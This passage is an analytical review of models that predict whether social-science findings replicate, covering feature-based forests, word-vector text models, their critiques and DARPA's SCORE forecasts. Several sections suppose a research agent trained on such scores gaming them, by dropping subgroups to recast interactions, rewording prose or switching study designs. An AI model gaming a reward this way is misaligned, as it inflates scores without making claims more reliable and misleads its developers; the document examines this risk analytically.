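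The ceiling can be much lower for individual claims. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the SCORE replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect, but the median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. With the median sample of 545, a study detects a true correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time, so even a forecaster who knew the exact effect size would be wrong about roughly a third of such replications.

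The Brier score has a corresponding floor. If a claim's true chance of replicating is p, the best possible forecast is p, and its expected score is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 0.9 and 0.23 when p is 0.65. So a mediocre Brier score can mean that the predictor lacks information, or that the claims' true chances of replicating were close to 50%. The second case is less damaging when the prediction is used as a reward, because 0.65 is the right reward for a claim that replicates 65% of the time.

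Part of the noise comes from reducing each replication to a yes or no. Altmejd and colleagues also predicted the replication's effect size as a fraction of the original, but the correlation between predicted and actual fractions fell from 0.38 in cross-validation to 0.25 on the 21 new studies. In *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects*, Heyard and Held (2025) instead model the difference between the original and replication effect sizes, giving more weight to pairs of studies with more precise estimates. Their method also distinguishes features associated with a larger average drop in effect size from features that make the drop less predictable.

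### Which features mattered

The forest relied most on the original study's power, p-value and effect size, which overlap heavily. Power was calculated as if the original estimate were exactly right, so it is little more than the p-value on another scale. There is similar evidence from finance, though it concerns reanalysis of the same data, not replication. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), a published t-statistic (similar to a z-value) about 2.7 times as large was associated with a 26-percentage-point higher probability of reproduction. No feature of the study design or the journal was significant once the model included all of them.

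Of the other features, interactions stood out most, replicating 20% of the time, against 53% for other effects. Altmejd and colleagues suggest that this is because measurement error in either variable makes an interaction harder to detect, and because researchers who find no main effect sometimes search for a subgroup in which it appears. They add that the gap may be partly spurious, since testing an interaction usually takes a larger sample and the replications may have lacked power.

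Findings replicated less often when the paper was longer, when it had more authors, or when the experiment did not pay participants for performance. Differences in language, location or type of participant between the original study and the replication had no robust association with the outcome.

*Challenging the N-Heuristic* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found no correlation between original sample size and replication success across 307 pairs of original and replication studies (−0.02), although many psychologists treat sample size as the best sign of a replicable study. Effect size correlated with success (0.21). Large studies tended to examine smaller effects, which offset the advantage of having more data. In a model that included both features, both predicted replication. A predictor that used sample size alone would therefore give an agent no reason to collect more data, even though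 doing so would make its claims more reliable.

Effect size has the opposite problem because of the winner's curse. With 20 people in each of two groups, a difference must reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant, compared with 0.20 for groups of 200. An agent that searches many small datasets for significant results will therefore report only large effects.

*Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023) looked at design features that earlier work had largely ignored. It used 176 replications from a graduate course at Stanford, and two raters judged 49% of them successful. Studies with a within-participants design, in which each participant experienced every condition, had an average success score of 0.65, against 0.36 for studies that gave different conditions to different people. Within-participants designs are more precise because they compare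 people with themselves. But participants who see every condition may guess the point of the experiment and respond accordingly, and Boyce and colleagues warn that this reaction could replicate even if the effect doesn't.

### What happens when authors know the features

Altmejd and colleagues imagined journal editors using the model, for example by asking for a replication whenever a submission scored below 0.7. They expected authors to respond, and thought some would do better science by no longer searching for fragile interactions, or by running larger studies when they want to test an interaction. Other responses would only make the model less accurate. If everyone writes shorter papers without changing the research, length gradually stops predicting replication. A model that uses authors' gender or seniority could also penalize people for who they are, and deleting those columns may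 not prevent this, since other features can carry the same information.

The table sorts the main features by whether changing them would change a claim's real chance of replicating. The last column is based on statistical reasoning, because the correlations in these datasets can't show causation.

| Feature | Pattern in past replications | Would changing it make a claim more replicable? |
|---|---|---|
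| Sample size | No pattern on its own; helps at a given effect size | Yes |
| P-value and power | Stronger results replicate more often | Yes, if more data produce the stronger result; no, if a search does |
| Effect size | Larger effects replicate more often | Yes, if a stronger treatment or better measurement produces it; no, if the estimate is lucky |
| Interaction | 20% replicate, against 53% of other effects | Only if the claim itself changes |
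| Within-participants design | Replicates more often | Probably, but it may also make an artifact repeatable |
| Paper length | Longer papers replicate less often | No |
| Author traits | Papers with more authors replicate less often | No, if only the author list changes |

Few of the features fall clearly on one side, and for the most predictive ones, whether a change is beneficial or harmful depends on how the agent makes it. For example, if a claim is about an interaction between reminders and age, an agent could drop the younger people from its dataset and report that reminders raise donations among older adults. The finding is the same, but the model would now treat it as a main effect, and the one-test tree would raise its score from 0.20 to 0.53. The change would also hide the subgroup search that may have made interactions a warning sign. Altmejd and colleagues' example of a beneficial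 response therefore has a harmful version, which takes far fewer resources than running a larger study.

The model uses author traits such as gender and academic rank, which an AI agent doesn't have. A developer would have to fill those columns with arbitrary values or remove them. Removing them would be more sensible, and Altmejd and colleagues expected that to reduce accuracy only slightly. It would also make sense to remove citations, since a new paper has none.

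### More data, less accuracy

A larger training set did not improve on the 2019 results. Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, used similar features for 299 replications and got an average AUC of 0.70. It fell to 0.67 when they trained on papers published before 2012 and tested on later ones, which is closer to how a developer would use a predictor. A linear method did best in their comparison, but not meaningfully better than a method built on decision trees. The original random forest's 0.07 advantage over the linear model may therefore have come partly from chance or from using the test data to choose the algorithm. Across Herzenstein and colleagues' random divisions of the data, the AUC varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.06.

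Boyce and colleagues warn that much of what researchers believe about the correlates of replication may be overfitted to the 100 studies in the Reproducibility Project: Psychology. Those studies supplied more than two thirds of Altmejd and colleagues' initial data and about a third of Herzenstein and colleagues'.

The SCORE program provided newer and more varied claims. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of the program's teams trained simulated traders on 41 features per claim. None of the program's three automated methods was consistently effective, and the Center for Open Science advised some caution about earlier successes. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* reports that SCORE's credibility measures were weakly correlated. The median correlation between repeatability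 and the other indicators was 0.08, ignoring sign, and the strongest was 0.55.

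## Models that read the text of psychology papers

Altmejd and colleagues' model requires someone to extract each feature from each paper, and its short list of features leaves out most of what a paper contains. A model that takes the text as input avoids both problems. The best-known model of this kind, and the one whose labels Lee criticized, comes from *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence* (Yang, Wu and Uzzi, 2020).

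### From words to a probability

The model turns a paper into a probability in three steps.

1. Give every word a vector, which is a list of numbers. Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Weed Out Faulty Scientific Research* (2020), an article from Uzzi's business school, explains that the team used two million scientific abstracts to record how often each word appeared next to every other word. Words that appear in similar company get similar vectors, so "survey" ends up close to "questionnaire".
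2. Average the vectors of all the words in the paper, counting a word once for each time it occurs. The result is a single vector for the whole paper.
3. Train a classifier on the vectors of papers with known replication outcomes. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, who rebuilt a later version of the model, list two classifiers: a random forest and a logistic regression, which adds up the numbers with different weights and converts the sum into a probability.

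Suppose each word's vector has only two numbers, with (0.2, 0.8) for "participants" and (0.6, 0.0) for "strong". A text that uses "participants" three times and "strong" once has the average vector (0.3, 0.6). Adding another "strong" changes the average to (0.36, 0.48). The real vectors are much longer, but changes in wording shift their average in the same way.

Averaging discards the order of the words. "The drug worked and the placebo did not" gets the same vector as "The placebo worked and the drug did not". The model can therefore pick up only which words a paper uses and how often, and can't check whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. The team also left out the sample sizes and test results so that the predictions would be based on the prose alone.

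### Why the text beat the statistics

Yang and colleagues trained the model on 96 papers from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, about 60% of which had failed to replicate. They then tested it on 317 other studies, which *The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yang, 2019) describes as spanning disciplines, methods and topics. The model classified 65% to 78% of them correctly, depending on the test set. Kellogg Insight puts the accuracy of prediction markets at 71% to 85%, but a market takes months to assess 100 papers, while the model takes a few minutes per paper.

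How good those figures are depends on the base rate. In a set like the training papers, always predicting failure would be right 60% of the time, so 65% would be a small improvement and 78% a substantial one. The claim that the model is about as good as a market also calls for some caution, because the New York Times (2026) later reported that AI predictions in the SCORE program were better than random but far from perfect.

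The model was more accurate with a paper's text than with its reported statistics. In Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the “Replication Crisis”* (2023), Uzzi explains that "a paper may have 5,000 words and only five important numbers", so the words can hold more information about replication. Uzzi adds that the numbers were "basically uncorrelated with replication". That is too strong as a general statement, because Altmejd and colleagues' forest reached an AUC of about 0.72 with only the original effect size and p-value. The comparison between text and statistics also relied on only 96 training papers, so it could easily come out differently on another sample.

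The text can also carry information that has little to do with the quality of the work. A paper's vocabulary, for example, usually makes its subfield obvious. In the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, half of the cognitive findings replicated, compared with a quarter of the social ones, so a predictor given only a paper's subfield would have an AUC of about 0.63 on that project.

Yang and colleagues looked for shortcuts of this kind and found no evidence that the predictions depended on discipline, topic or persuasive words. The predictions also hardly changed when they gave the model the authors' gender and the prestige of their institutions. These checks are reassuring about crude biases, but adding gender and prestige would also change little if the text already conveyed them. The team could not identify which patterns the model used, though they found that certain word combinations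 correlated with replication. Herzenstein and colleagues summarize this result as more rare combinations in papers that failed to replicate.

### Scores for 14,126 papers

The same three researchers then applied the method to a whole discipline in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023). They trained a new version on the main texts of 388 papers with known replication outcomes and used it to score 14,126 papers, nearly all that six leading psychology journals published between 2000 and 2019. The table gives average scores from Kellogg Insight and from University of Notre Dame's *Machine learning model has the potential to scale up replication research*.

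| Papers | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.42 |
| Experiments | about 0.39 |
| Other types of study | about 0.50 |
| Personality psychology | 0.55 |
| Organizational psychology | 0.50 |
| Developmental psychology | 0.36 |

Papers scored higher when their authors had more publications and citations over their careers. The prestige of an author's university and the paper's own citation count made no difference. Media attention was the strongest correlate of a low score. Yang suggests that journalists prefer surprising results, which replicate less often. Average scores rose between 2010 and 2019.

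Almost all of these findings are about the model's scores, since nobody has tried to replicate most of the 14,126 papers. "Experiments have a 39% chance of replicating" means that the model gave experiments an average score of 0.39. Wu and colleagues could check a few of the patterns against papers whose findings had been tested in replications. Among those papers too, successful replication was correlated with the first author's career citations but not with the paper's own citations.

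The overall average is not very informative on its own, because a classifier tends to reproduce the success rate of its training data on similar papers. 42% is also the success rate in Herzenstein and colleagues' collection of replications, which draws on many of the same projects. Other researchers have still treated the average as further evidence of a replication problem. *The hidden complexity of the simple world of basic experimental psychology* cites it right after the psychology project's 36% and describes it as "a similar picture". The two figures are not independent, because the psychology project supplied many of the model's training labels.

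The gap between experiments and other studies may be real. Uzzi points out that journals tend to publish only experiments that reach significance, and that many experiments use undergraduates from a single university. But if the gap were built into a reward, an agent could gain about 0.11 by running surveys instead of experiments, even though Uzzi calls experiments the best way to verify a causal relationship.

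### Duplicate papers and language style

Mottelson and Kontogiorgos tried to reproduce the 2023 model. They received the data and part of the original code, and rewrote the rest in another programming language. They found 37 duplicate entries among the 388 training papers. They also found that three papers were labeled both as replicating and as failing to replicate because different teams had obtained different results.

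Duplicate papers can make a model look better than it is. If one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the model can get the answer right by matching the text, without learning anything that applies to new papers. Judging by the results of the three versions, though, the duplicates probably weren't responsible for the model's accuracy.

| | Original | Rebuilt with the same data | Rebuilt with cleaned data |
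|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 388 | 388 | 348 |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 68% | 63% | 70% |
| Correlation of score with p-value | −0.42 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| Correlation of score with sample size | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The version without duplicates was the most accurate, but Mottelson and Kontogiorgos had also tuned its settings and simplified its inputs, so the gain can't be credited only to removing duplicates. To simplify the inputs, they dropped the word vectors built from two million abstracts and used only word counts, giving more weight to words that are frequent in one paper and rare in the others. The word vectors were apparently unnecessary.

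Their more important objection concerns what the scores measure. Wu and colleagues had removed p-values and sample sizes from the text, yet the scores still correlated with both, which they took as a sign that the model had picked up real causes of replicability. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos applied the same test to 220 measures of language, such as the number of nouns, and 75 correlated significantly with the scores, when chance alone would produce about 11. After they corrected for the number of tests, five remained significant. One was the number of named entities (such as people, places and organizations), which had a correlation of −0.45 with the scores. The rebuilt model's scores were more closely related to the number of names in a paper than to its p-value.

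These correlations undermine the argument from p-values and sample sizes. If a correlation with the p-value shows that the model detects a cause of replicability, a correlation twice as large with the number of names should show the same, but deleting names from a paper wouldn't make its finding more likely to replicate. The correlations don't prove that the model is wrong about any paper, however. A study of political attitudes mentions more people and places than a study of visual memory, and if findings about political attitudes replicate less often, counting names will help a forecaster.

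Mottelson and Kontogiorgos also warn against comparing subfields. Wu and colleagues assigned papers to subfields mainly by journal, and each journal has its own conventions and length limits, so differences in scores may reflect house style. For example, developmental psychology's average rose notably when Mottelson and Kontogiorgos scored the papers with their cleaned model. A quote in the University of Notre Dame's release attributes the subfield's original low score to the difficulty of recruiting large samples of children.

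### Papers unlike the training set

The psychologist Molly Crockett and four colleagues published a second critical letter in the same journal. Two of them explained its arguments for a wider audience in AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*.

They object that 388 papers is an extremely small training set, and that Wu and colleagues applied the model to journals and subfields very different from those it was trained on. Even a modest shift like this can make a machine learning model much less accurate. The problem is worse for one use the team had proposed, scoring studies that are nearly impossible to repeat because they took ten years or involved a hard-to-reach population. Those studies are the least like the training set. *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions*, a study of biomedical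 experiments, similarly warns that the known correlates of replication explain a modest amount of the variation and may not carry over to other fields.

The letter also argues that anyone could game the model, because its inputs are superficial features of the text that researchers can change at will. Its accuracy would therefore not last long once funders or journals acted on the scores. The letter cites Goodhart's law and predicts that the effect will be greatest where the stakes are highest, as in funding decisions.

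Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) answered both letters in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos*, defending machine learning's "scientific significance and future impact on replicability research". AI Snake Oil complains that the reply focused on one of the letter's citations and did not engage with the substance of the criticism, but that is one side's account. The team's own papers contain a partial answer. The 2020 model was still 65% to 78% accurate on studies from several disciplines that it had not trained on. The team also presented the model as a complement to other methods, useful for deciding which studies to replicate by hand. A wrong score does less harm there than in a funding decision, because the replication itself will expose the mistake.

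This only partly answers the worry about papers unlike those the model was trained on. Somebody chose to replicate each of the labeled papers, and AI Snake Oil adds that the training papers come from journals usually considered prestigious. Tests on labeled papers can't show how well the model works on papers that nobody would have chosen to replicate.

Uzzi's team and the critics disagree about gaming because they have different users of the scores in mind. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight that the team began "with the belief that no scientist is trying to publish bad work". Such scientists would respond to a low score by rechecking their work. The critics were thinking of authors who want a grant and would rewrite the paper instead. A research agent trained on the scores is much closer to the critics' case, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

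### What text adds to the known features

Herzenstein and colleagues directly tested whether writing style predicts replication once a paper's topic and statistics are known, a question neither letter settles. Of their 299 replications, 193 came from large projects and the rest were individual studies that other teams had registered in advance.

The metadata (everything except the text) included features like those in Altmejd and colleagues' model, 45 topic keywords, which project ran the replication, and whether the original authors had advised the replication team. Herzenstein and colleagues averaged the text's word vectors, much as Yang and colleagues had done, and also computed style measures that a person can interpret. Most of these measures came from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that counts how many words in a text belong to each of its dictionaries, such as "positive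 emotions" or "future tense".

They trained each model on about 80% of the studies, tested it on the remaining 60 or so, and repeated this for 10,000 random splits. They always kept studies from the same article in the same set, which rules out the kind of leak that duplicates can cause. The table shows average AUCs for three portions of text: the description of the replicated study, the full article, and the abstract.

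| Inputs | Study description | Full article | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0.696 | 0.696 | 0.675 |
| Word vectors only | 0.703 | 0.699 | 0.646 |
| Style measures only | 0.683 | 0.671 | 0.572 |
| Metadata and all text measures | 0.725 | 0.716 | 0.666 |

The words of a study description are about as informative as all the metadata, and nobody has to code them by hand. Combining the two raises the AUC from 0.696 to 0.725, so the model correctly ranks about three more out of every hundred pairs of one study that replicated and one that didn't. The small gain suggests that words and metadata mostly carry the same information. Abstracts add nothing, perhaps because journals prescribe how authors write them.

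Adding the study description improved the AUC in 70% of the 10,000 random divisions. This is weaker evidence than the number of repetitions might suggest, because every division reuses the same 299 studies. Repeating the division averages out chance differences in how the studies were split, but not chance in which studies were replicated in the first place.

Text helped far more in the test on papers from 2012 and later, where it raised the AUC from 0.673 to 0.820. This suggests that the cues lasted for some years, but the result comes from a single split with only 63 test studies, so part of the gain could be due to chance.

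They also compared the model's predictions with prediction market prices for 99 studies. The correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.61 when they added the text, and they infer that traders had picked up the same signals from the papers. The evidence for this is weak because the model used in this comparison had trained on all 299 studies, including those 99. Adding inputs lets a model fit the outcomes of its training studies more closely. Market prices also track outcomes, so the correlation could rise even if no trader paid attention to the prose.

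### The words linked to success and failure

Herzenstein and colleagues tested how each style measure related to replication, holding the metadata constant. The table shows the clearest results for the study descriptions. A positive coefficient means that studies with more of these words replicated more often.

| Type of word | Examples | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | each, more, all | 0.47 | below 0.01 |
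| Prepositions | of, in, for | 0.36 | below 0.05 |
| Certainty | all, total | 0.30 | below 0.05 |
| Question words | which, when, whether | 0.26 | below 0.10 |
| Future tense | will, may, predicted | −0.26 | below 0.10 |
| "We" words | we, our, us | −0.29 | below 0.10 |
| Abstract language | an index built from several measures | −0.41 | below 0.05 |
| Anxiety | aversion, fear, pressure | −0.41 | below 0.05 |
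| Touch and feeling | feel, hand, weight | −0.42 | below 0.05 |
| Positive emotions | positive, strong, important | −0.43 | below 0.05 |

They also measured how closely each text followed the structure of a typical story, which sets a scene, builds up a conflict and resolves it. Studies whose texts had more build-up and resolution replicated less often (p = 0.035).

Herzenstein and colleagues interpret the pattern as a contrast between candor and persuasion. They suggest that researchers with replicable studies write in detail and with confidence, while those with weaker studies stay vague and compensate with upbeat language, an authoritative "we" and a good story. Herzenstein and colleagues draw on research into fraud, fake reviews and loan applications, where similar language is associated with deception, but stress that a failed replication doesn't imply that anyone lied.

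The individual results are weaker than this interpretation suggests. Herzenstein and colleagues tested about 60 style measures, and about eight passed the 0.05 threshold, compared with about three expected by chance. They had not registered the analysis in advance. Some of the words also seem to reflect topic more than style. Studies with words such as "play" and "music" replicated more often, and studies with words about fear or touch replicated less often, which probably reflects differences in subject matter that 45 keywords didn't capture.

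The dictionaries are also crude. "Positive" counts as an emotion word even in "a positive correlation". Herzenstein and colleagues treat words from the affiliation dictionary as a sign that authors are relying on their authority, but one of the most frequent of these words in the papers is "interaction". In an experimental paper, that is usually a statistical term, and interactions are known to replicate poorly. The analysis controls for whether the replicated claim was an interaction, but a study description may report several other interactions.

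### Do authors' doubts show in their prose?

Uzzi and Herzenstein's team both suggest that style predicts replication because authors have a sense of how solid their results are, and this affects how they write. Uzzi gives the example of a researcher who remembers that participants arrived soaked by rain on the day of the experiment. The researcher decides that this didn't matter and leaves it out of the paper, but a lingering doubt slightly changes the wording. The idea comes from discourse analysis, which has found that people unknowingly phrase things differently depending on how confident they are.

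Herzenstein and colleagues found that style measures from the description of the replicated study were more useful than the same measures from the full article, improving on the metadata in 65% of divisions compared with 55%. This would be expected if authors felt surer about some of their studies than others, but also if the description contains more detail about the study's design.

The other evidence comes from six articles in the collection that each contained both a study that replicated and one that didn't. Studies in the same article share authors, a journal and a general topic, so these can't explain differences in their wording. For 26 of 62 style measures, the gap between the two kinds of study was larger than 0.3 standard deviations, and 20 of those 26 gaps were in the same direction as in the main analysis.

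Herzenstein and colleagues call this analysis cursory, and the number of gaps is no evidence. With only six pairs, random variation alone would push about 31 of the 62 measures past 0.3, which is more than they found. The agreement in direction is more interesting, since they found it in 20 of 26 measures and chance would give 13. But many words count toward several dictionaries, so the 26 measures are far from independent, and the sibling studies were also part of the main analysis.

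The sibling studies that replicated also had lower p-values and larger effects. Researchers could see those numbers while writing, and people naturally describe a strong result more firmly than a weak one. If the models are picking up on this rather than on private doubt, the text mostly repeats information already in the statistics. But the main analysis controls for the p-value and effect size, and text still added a little, so this can't be the full explanation unless the controls miss part of a result's strength.

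The link between a paper's wording and whether it replicates could have other explanations. Careful researchers may both run better studies and describe them more precisely, even if they have no particular feeling about the result. Herzenstein and colleagues lean toward this in places, suggesting that detailed prose comes from meticulous work. They also suggest that researchers who write story-like papers may start from a theory and set out to confirm it, while others explore the data first. The evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Someone would have to ask researchers how confident they were before any replication and check whether their answers account for the link.

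### Why the cue depends on what authors are trying to do

It matters little for a reward which explanation is right. In each, the wording is a by-product of doubt, care or the strength of the result, and changing the wording changes none of these. Style was informative in these papers because researchers wrote them for reviewers and readers, and no replication predictor was scoring them.

The coefficients give a rough idea of how much an author could gain by writing for the predictor. Their standard errors suggest that Herzenstein and colleagues measured each type of word in standard deviations. If a study starts with a predicted probability of replication of 42%, the average in their data, its author could raise that to about 71% in the model that includes all the selected measures. The author would need to increase the use of quantifiers and the present tense by one standard deviation each,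 and reduce positive words and the future tense by the same amount. These edits would not change the study's data or claim, so its real chance of replication would stay the same.

Some changes of wording could help a little. Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that reviewers of vague manuscripts ask when the results hold and why they break down under some conditions. In answering properly, an author may narrow the claim to the conditions the data support, or discover a weakness in the study. But a program that counts words would give much the same score if the author merely added sentences with "when" and "whether".

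For that reason, giving researchers feedback before they submit a study, one of the uses Yang and colleagues proposed, is riskier than sorting existing papers. Kellogg Insight reported in 2023 that the team was building a website where authors could score their own manuscripts. An author who scores a draft, revises it and scores it again is doing by hand what a training algorithm does with an agent thousands of times. An agent's prose may also lack the cue from the start, since a language model can describe strong and weak results in the same tone.

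Herzenstein and colleagues warn that a model trained on older papers might stop predicting the replicability of newer ones, perhaps because the findings of their study had spread. They recommend recalibrating the model as new replications become available. That could work if authors changed their writing over several years. But a replication in psychology takes about 300 days from choosing the claim to finishing the analysis, according to the University of Notre Dame, which is too slow to keep up with an agent that can rewrite a paper in minutes.

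## Human and machine forecasts in DARPA's SCORE program

Altmejd, Uzzi, Herzenstein and their colleagues each had at most a few hundred replication outcomes to train on. DARPA's SCORE program tried to get around this shortage by collecting expert forecasts for about 3,000 papers and having three teams build algorithms to predict those forecasts. The experts' forecasts were informative, but the algorithms could not tell which claims would replicate. A developer who wanted to use a replication predictor as a reward would face the same shortage of outcomes and might also be tempted to train on expert forecasts instead.

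### What DARPA asked for

The US Department of Defense uses social science to make plans and build models, but its staff have no quick way to know which findings to rely on. According to The New York Times, Adam Russell, then a program manager at DARPA, envisioned a kind of credit score for science. In its 2018 call for proposals, *Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE)*, DARPA asked for automated tools that would give each claim a confidence score at least as reliable as the best expert methods. It required the tools to explain their scores and ruled out "blackbox" algorithms. It wanted each claim scored within an hour by the middle of the program and within half an hour by the end. Work began in 2019.

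DARPA set different tests for people and machines. Experts had to be at least 80% accurate when checked against real replications and reanalyses. Algorithms' scores had to overlap with the best expert scores, by 75% at first and 95% at the end, but DARPA set no target for their accuracy against real replications. The call's table of goals lists this measure as "distribution overlap", which an algorithm can achieve without ranking claims correctly. Suppose experts score 100 claims and a program assigns the same 100 scores to the claims in random order. The two distributions overlap perfectly, but the program's expected AUC is 0.5.

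*Confidence Levels for the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, DARPA's 2017 request for ideas, asked how to stop people from gaming a summed score, in which high marks in several categories could hide a critical failure in another. In its 2018 call, DARPA asked teams to propose tests of how easily someone could game the algorithms, and it scheduled tests in month 30 of whether the algorithms could detect gaming. But it set no target for these tests, and the Center for Open Science's summary of SCORE's findings mentions no result from them. Requiring explanations also makes gaming easier, because an author who learns why their paper scored low knows what to change.

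### How the program was organised

DARPA split the work into data, experts and algorithms, and barred any person or organisation from working on more than one. This kept the forecasters away from the replications that would test their forecasts.

The Center for Open Science was in charge of the data. Social Science Space's *DARPA Aims to Score Social and Behavioral Research* (2019) reported that the Center had signed a three-year, $7.6 million agreement to build a database of 30,000 claims, and that experts would assess a tenth of them. The final sample covered 3,900 papers from 62 journals in fields from criminology to finance. The Center also coordinated the replications, about half of which succeeded.

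Two teams collected expert forecasts for the same 3,000 papers. Replication Markets, led by Charles Twardy at Amentum, used prediction markets and surveys with incentives for accuracy. The repliCATS project, led by Fiona Fidler at the University of Melbourne, had small groups hold structured discussions of each claim, then combined their estimates mathematically.

Three more teams built the algorithms: Synthetic Markets at Pennsylvania State University, MACROSCORE at the University of Southern California, and A+ at the company TwoSix Technologies.

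### How accurate the experts were

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) checked both sets of expert forecasts against 37 high-powered replications. An earlier paper, *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola et al., 2021), pooled the forecasts that accompanied four replication projects: the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, the replications of economics experiments, Many Labs 2, and the replications of experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*.

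| Method | Claims tested | Correct | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier prediction markets | 103 | 73% | – |
| Earlier surveys | 103 | 66% | – |
| Replication Markets (SCORE) | 37 | 73% | 0.76 |
| repliCATS (SCORE) | 37 | 68% | 0.76 |

The SCORE figures are medians. Accuracy ranged from 68% to 76% for Replication Markets and from 59% to 78% for repliCATS, probably depending on how the teams combined individual judgments. The Center for Open Science's announcement gives 76% and 78%, the top of each range. Neither method reached DARPA's 80% target, which may have been unrealistic given how much luck affects a replication. The estimates are also imprecise. If about half of the 37 replications succeeded, an AUC of 0.76 has a margin of error of about ±0.16.

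The New York Times reported that SCORE's experts were right about three quarters of the time across 132 replications, not 37. The newspaper may have used a later and larger set of outcomes. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 1 Results* also reports 132 claims in the first round of the public contest that followed SCORE, so the number may come from there. Accuracy is roughly the same for both sample sizes, but increasing the sample from 37 to 132 replications would reduce the margin of error on 75% from about 14 percentage points to about 7.

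The figure of 0.52 that some authors cite for the earlier markets is more likely a correlation between prices and outcomes than an accuracy or an AUC. An accuracy or AUC of 0.52 would mean the traders were barely better than guessing, but 73% of their predictions were correct. Gordon and colleagues found correlations of 0.58 for the markets and 0.56 for the surveys. If the prices of successful and failed studies follow bell curves with the same spread, even a correlation of 0.52 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.80.

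The markets' predictions of failure were much more accurate than their predictions of success. Of the 103 findings, 31 had a market price below 0.50, and only 3 of those replicated. The other 72 were predicted to replicate, but 25 did not. Gordon and colleagues suggest that some of those 25 were real effects that the replications lacked the power to detect. The forecasts were also too optimistic overall, with an expected replication rate of 63% in the markets and 61% in the surveys, compared with an actual rate of 49%. A reward based on such forecasts would therefore be too high on average, and less reliable for claims with high forecasts than for those with low ones.

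### What the three systems read

The MACROSCORE team wanted to judge a paper in context, whereas most earlier predictors looked at it in isolation. According to the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI), the team gathered data from more than 250 million academic papers and turned it into a knowledge graph, a network that records how real-world entities are related. Jay Pujara, who led the team, said it wanted to be more "holistic" than models that look only at features such as sample size and p-values.

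*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) lists the methods behind the three systems as synthetic prediction markets, interpretable feature-based models, reasoning over knowledge graphs, and semantic parsing with argument structures. Semantic parsing turns sentences into a structured form that a program can process, and an argument structure links a claim to the evidence offered for it. A+ probably used semantic parsing with argument structures, since the other two teams used the market and the knowledge graph. In principle, such a system could detect that a conclusion goes beyond the reported result, which a model that averages word vectors cannot do.

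The Synthetic Markets system replaces the human traders in a prediction market with simple programs. *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype, and Chakravorti and colleagues describe a later version. Both work in roughly the same way.

1. Software extracts 41 features from the paper and from databases about it. These numbers define a point in a 41-dimensional space, in which similar papers lie close together.
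2. The system places traders at the points of past studies with known replication outcomes. A trader placed at a study that replicated buys only "will replicate" contracts, and one placed at a study that failed buys only "will not replicate" contracts.
3. Each trader has a region around it and buys only if the new paper falls inside. The region changes with the price, so a trader that buys at 0.50 may stop at 0.80.
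4. Each purchase moves the price, which starts at 0.50.
5. When the market closes, the price of a "will replicate" contract becomes the paper's confidence score.

A logarithmic scoring rule, which many human prediction markets also use, sets the price in step 4:

price = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(y − n)/b))

Here y is the number of "will replicate" contracts sold so far, n is the number of "will not replicate" contracts sold, and b controls how far each purchase moves the price. With b = 5, five purchases of "will replicate" raise the price from 0.50 to 0.73, and two purchases of "will not replicate" then lower it to 0.65. The result resembles a vote among the most similar past studies. Treating the price as a probability is only a convention, because the price also depends on how many traders take part and how much money they have.

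Training sets the shape of each trader's region. For 50 generations, the prototype ran markets on past studies, deleted the traders that lost money, and copied the profitable ones, mixing their settings and making small random changes. The record of trades provides the explanation DARPA wanted, because a user can see which traders bought and what kind of past study each one represents.

Only 7 of the 41 features are statistical, such as the p-value, the sample size and the number of hypotheses tested. The others describe the paper's citations and references, its journal, its authors, its subject and whether it acknowledges funding. A research agent's new paper would lack about half of these inputs, just as it would lack some of the features on Altmejd and colleagues' list.

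### Accurate on the papers it chose to score

Rajtmajer and colleagues tested the prototype in 2022 on 192 papers from five replication projects, training it on four fifths of the papers and testing it on the rest, in rotation. It correctly classified 89% of the papers it scored, compared with roughly 70% for Altmejd and colleagues' random forest.

But it scored only 68 of the 192 papers, because no past study was similar enough to the other 124 for a trader to take part. Rajtmajer and colleagues present this as a trade-off between coverage and accuracy. With coin flips for the unscored papers, overall accuracy would have been about 64%. The test may also have been easier than real use, because papers from the same projects, and often the same journals and years, were in both the training and the test data. SCORE's claims came from a much wider range of fields, so fewer would have had a close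 match among past studies.

A system that can leave papers unscored is useful for sorting literature, since a reader can send those papers to an expert. It is awkward to use as a reward because the developer has to decide what reward an unscored claim should receive. A reward of 0 would discourage the agent from writing anything unlike past research. A reward of 0.50, the market's opening price, would favor an unusual claim over a familiar one priced below 0.50.

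### Why the systems failed

The 2026 results were much worse. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues report that the three systems, all designed to predict expert judgments, achieved only "modest calibration" to the distribution of those judgments and failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

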